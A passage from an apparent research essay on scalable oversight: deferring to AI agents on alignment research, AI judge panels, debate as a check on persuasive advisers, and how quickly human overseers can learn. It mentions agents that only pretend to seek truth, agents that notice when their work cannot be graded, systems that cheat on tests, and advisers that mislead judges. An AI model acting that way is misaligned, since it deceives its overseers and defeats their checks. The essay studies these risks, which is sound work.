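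*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, a forum post, goes further and argues that people could eventually defer to AI systems on alignment itself. To address the worry that people who can't do this research will reward plausible nonsense, the post suggests that they grade AI agents on how they reason, such as how they respond to new evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. Developers could test the agents by keeping research from after 2020 out of the training data and checking whether the agents rediscover its main results. A panel of such agents could then advise on questions like whether to release a model.

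Under this plan, people need to know whether the agents are trustworthy, but they don't need to understand the research. The post accepts that the plan fails if the agents only pretend to seek the truth, so developers would have to rule that out first. Commenters added that mistakes in an AI's work can be so subtle that finding them takes longer than doing the work oneself, and that an agent may be able to tell when it has moved on to research that nobody can grade. Another commenter distinguished using AI systems to speed up safety research, which limited systems could do, from handing the research over to them.

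A panel of judges doesn't remove the need for trust either, particularly if its members are alike. Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. With a mix of models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

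AI overseers could greatly reduce how much people have to learn. But somebody must still decide which system to trust first, and to do that they need to understand how it was trained, how it was tested and how it might cheat on the tests. They can't safely learn this from the system alone.

### Better teachers may be better persuaders

A system that can find the explanation a student needs can probably also find the argument that will mislead her. Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued for the truth to judges who had started out wrong, 75% of them ended up right. When it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, only 49% stayed right. The adviser was therefore more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

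An opponent reduces this danger. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates. The debaters' own beliefs may also help a little, if the finding in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) holds for factual questions. But that study used subjective questions with no agreed answers, and a model can believe something false.

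Barnes suggests further protections. The judge could question a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate, which wouldn't know what the debater later needed to say to stay consistent. Other people could watch for manipulation, and the rules could ban some kinds of rhetoric. She thinks these measures would fix many of the obvious problems but isn't confident they would be enough.

AI systems can already out-argue elite debaters, so avoiding research on teaching wouldn't prevent persuasion. The research could help by developing tests that give no credit for persuasion alone. But such tests require known correct answers. When there are none, the overseer has to rely on how the same system behaved on tasks where people could check it.

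### Slow students and better models

People may learn too slowly for teaching to keep up with what models produce. An expert who needed a week to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take nearly 14 years to get through them all. As models got faster, people would fall further behind, however good the models' explanations were.

This rules out teaching overseers everything a system knows, but they need only what bears on their decision. Different people can learn different parts, and programs like Lean can do much of the checking. A better teacher also matters more when students have little time. If good explanations cut the week to a day, one person could read the manuscripts in about two years, or 20 people in little more than a month. Christiano and colleagues' worry about cost still applies to knowledge that would be too expensive to teach, however good the teacher.

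Good teaching may come with general progress in AI, without special research. Stronger models can draw on more knowledge and explain the same idea in more ways. AI tutors helped students in several recent trials, and developers have a commercial reason to improve them.

OpenAI's manuscripts are some evidence against this. A model that could produce hundreds of new results still wrote at least one paper that an expert found unreadable, and people edited its paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. But most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and OpenAI may not have trained the model to write for mathematicians. The same model might write much better if rewarded for clarity. The argument from oversight recommends such training, so its success wouldn't show that models learn to teach well without being trained to.

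Progress in ordinary tutoring will probably help overseers, since tracking a student's confusion is useful in any subject. It will help least with ideas that only the model understands, because nobody else can write a test of whether the overseer has understood them.
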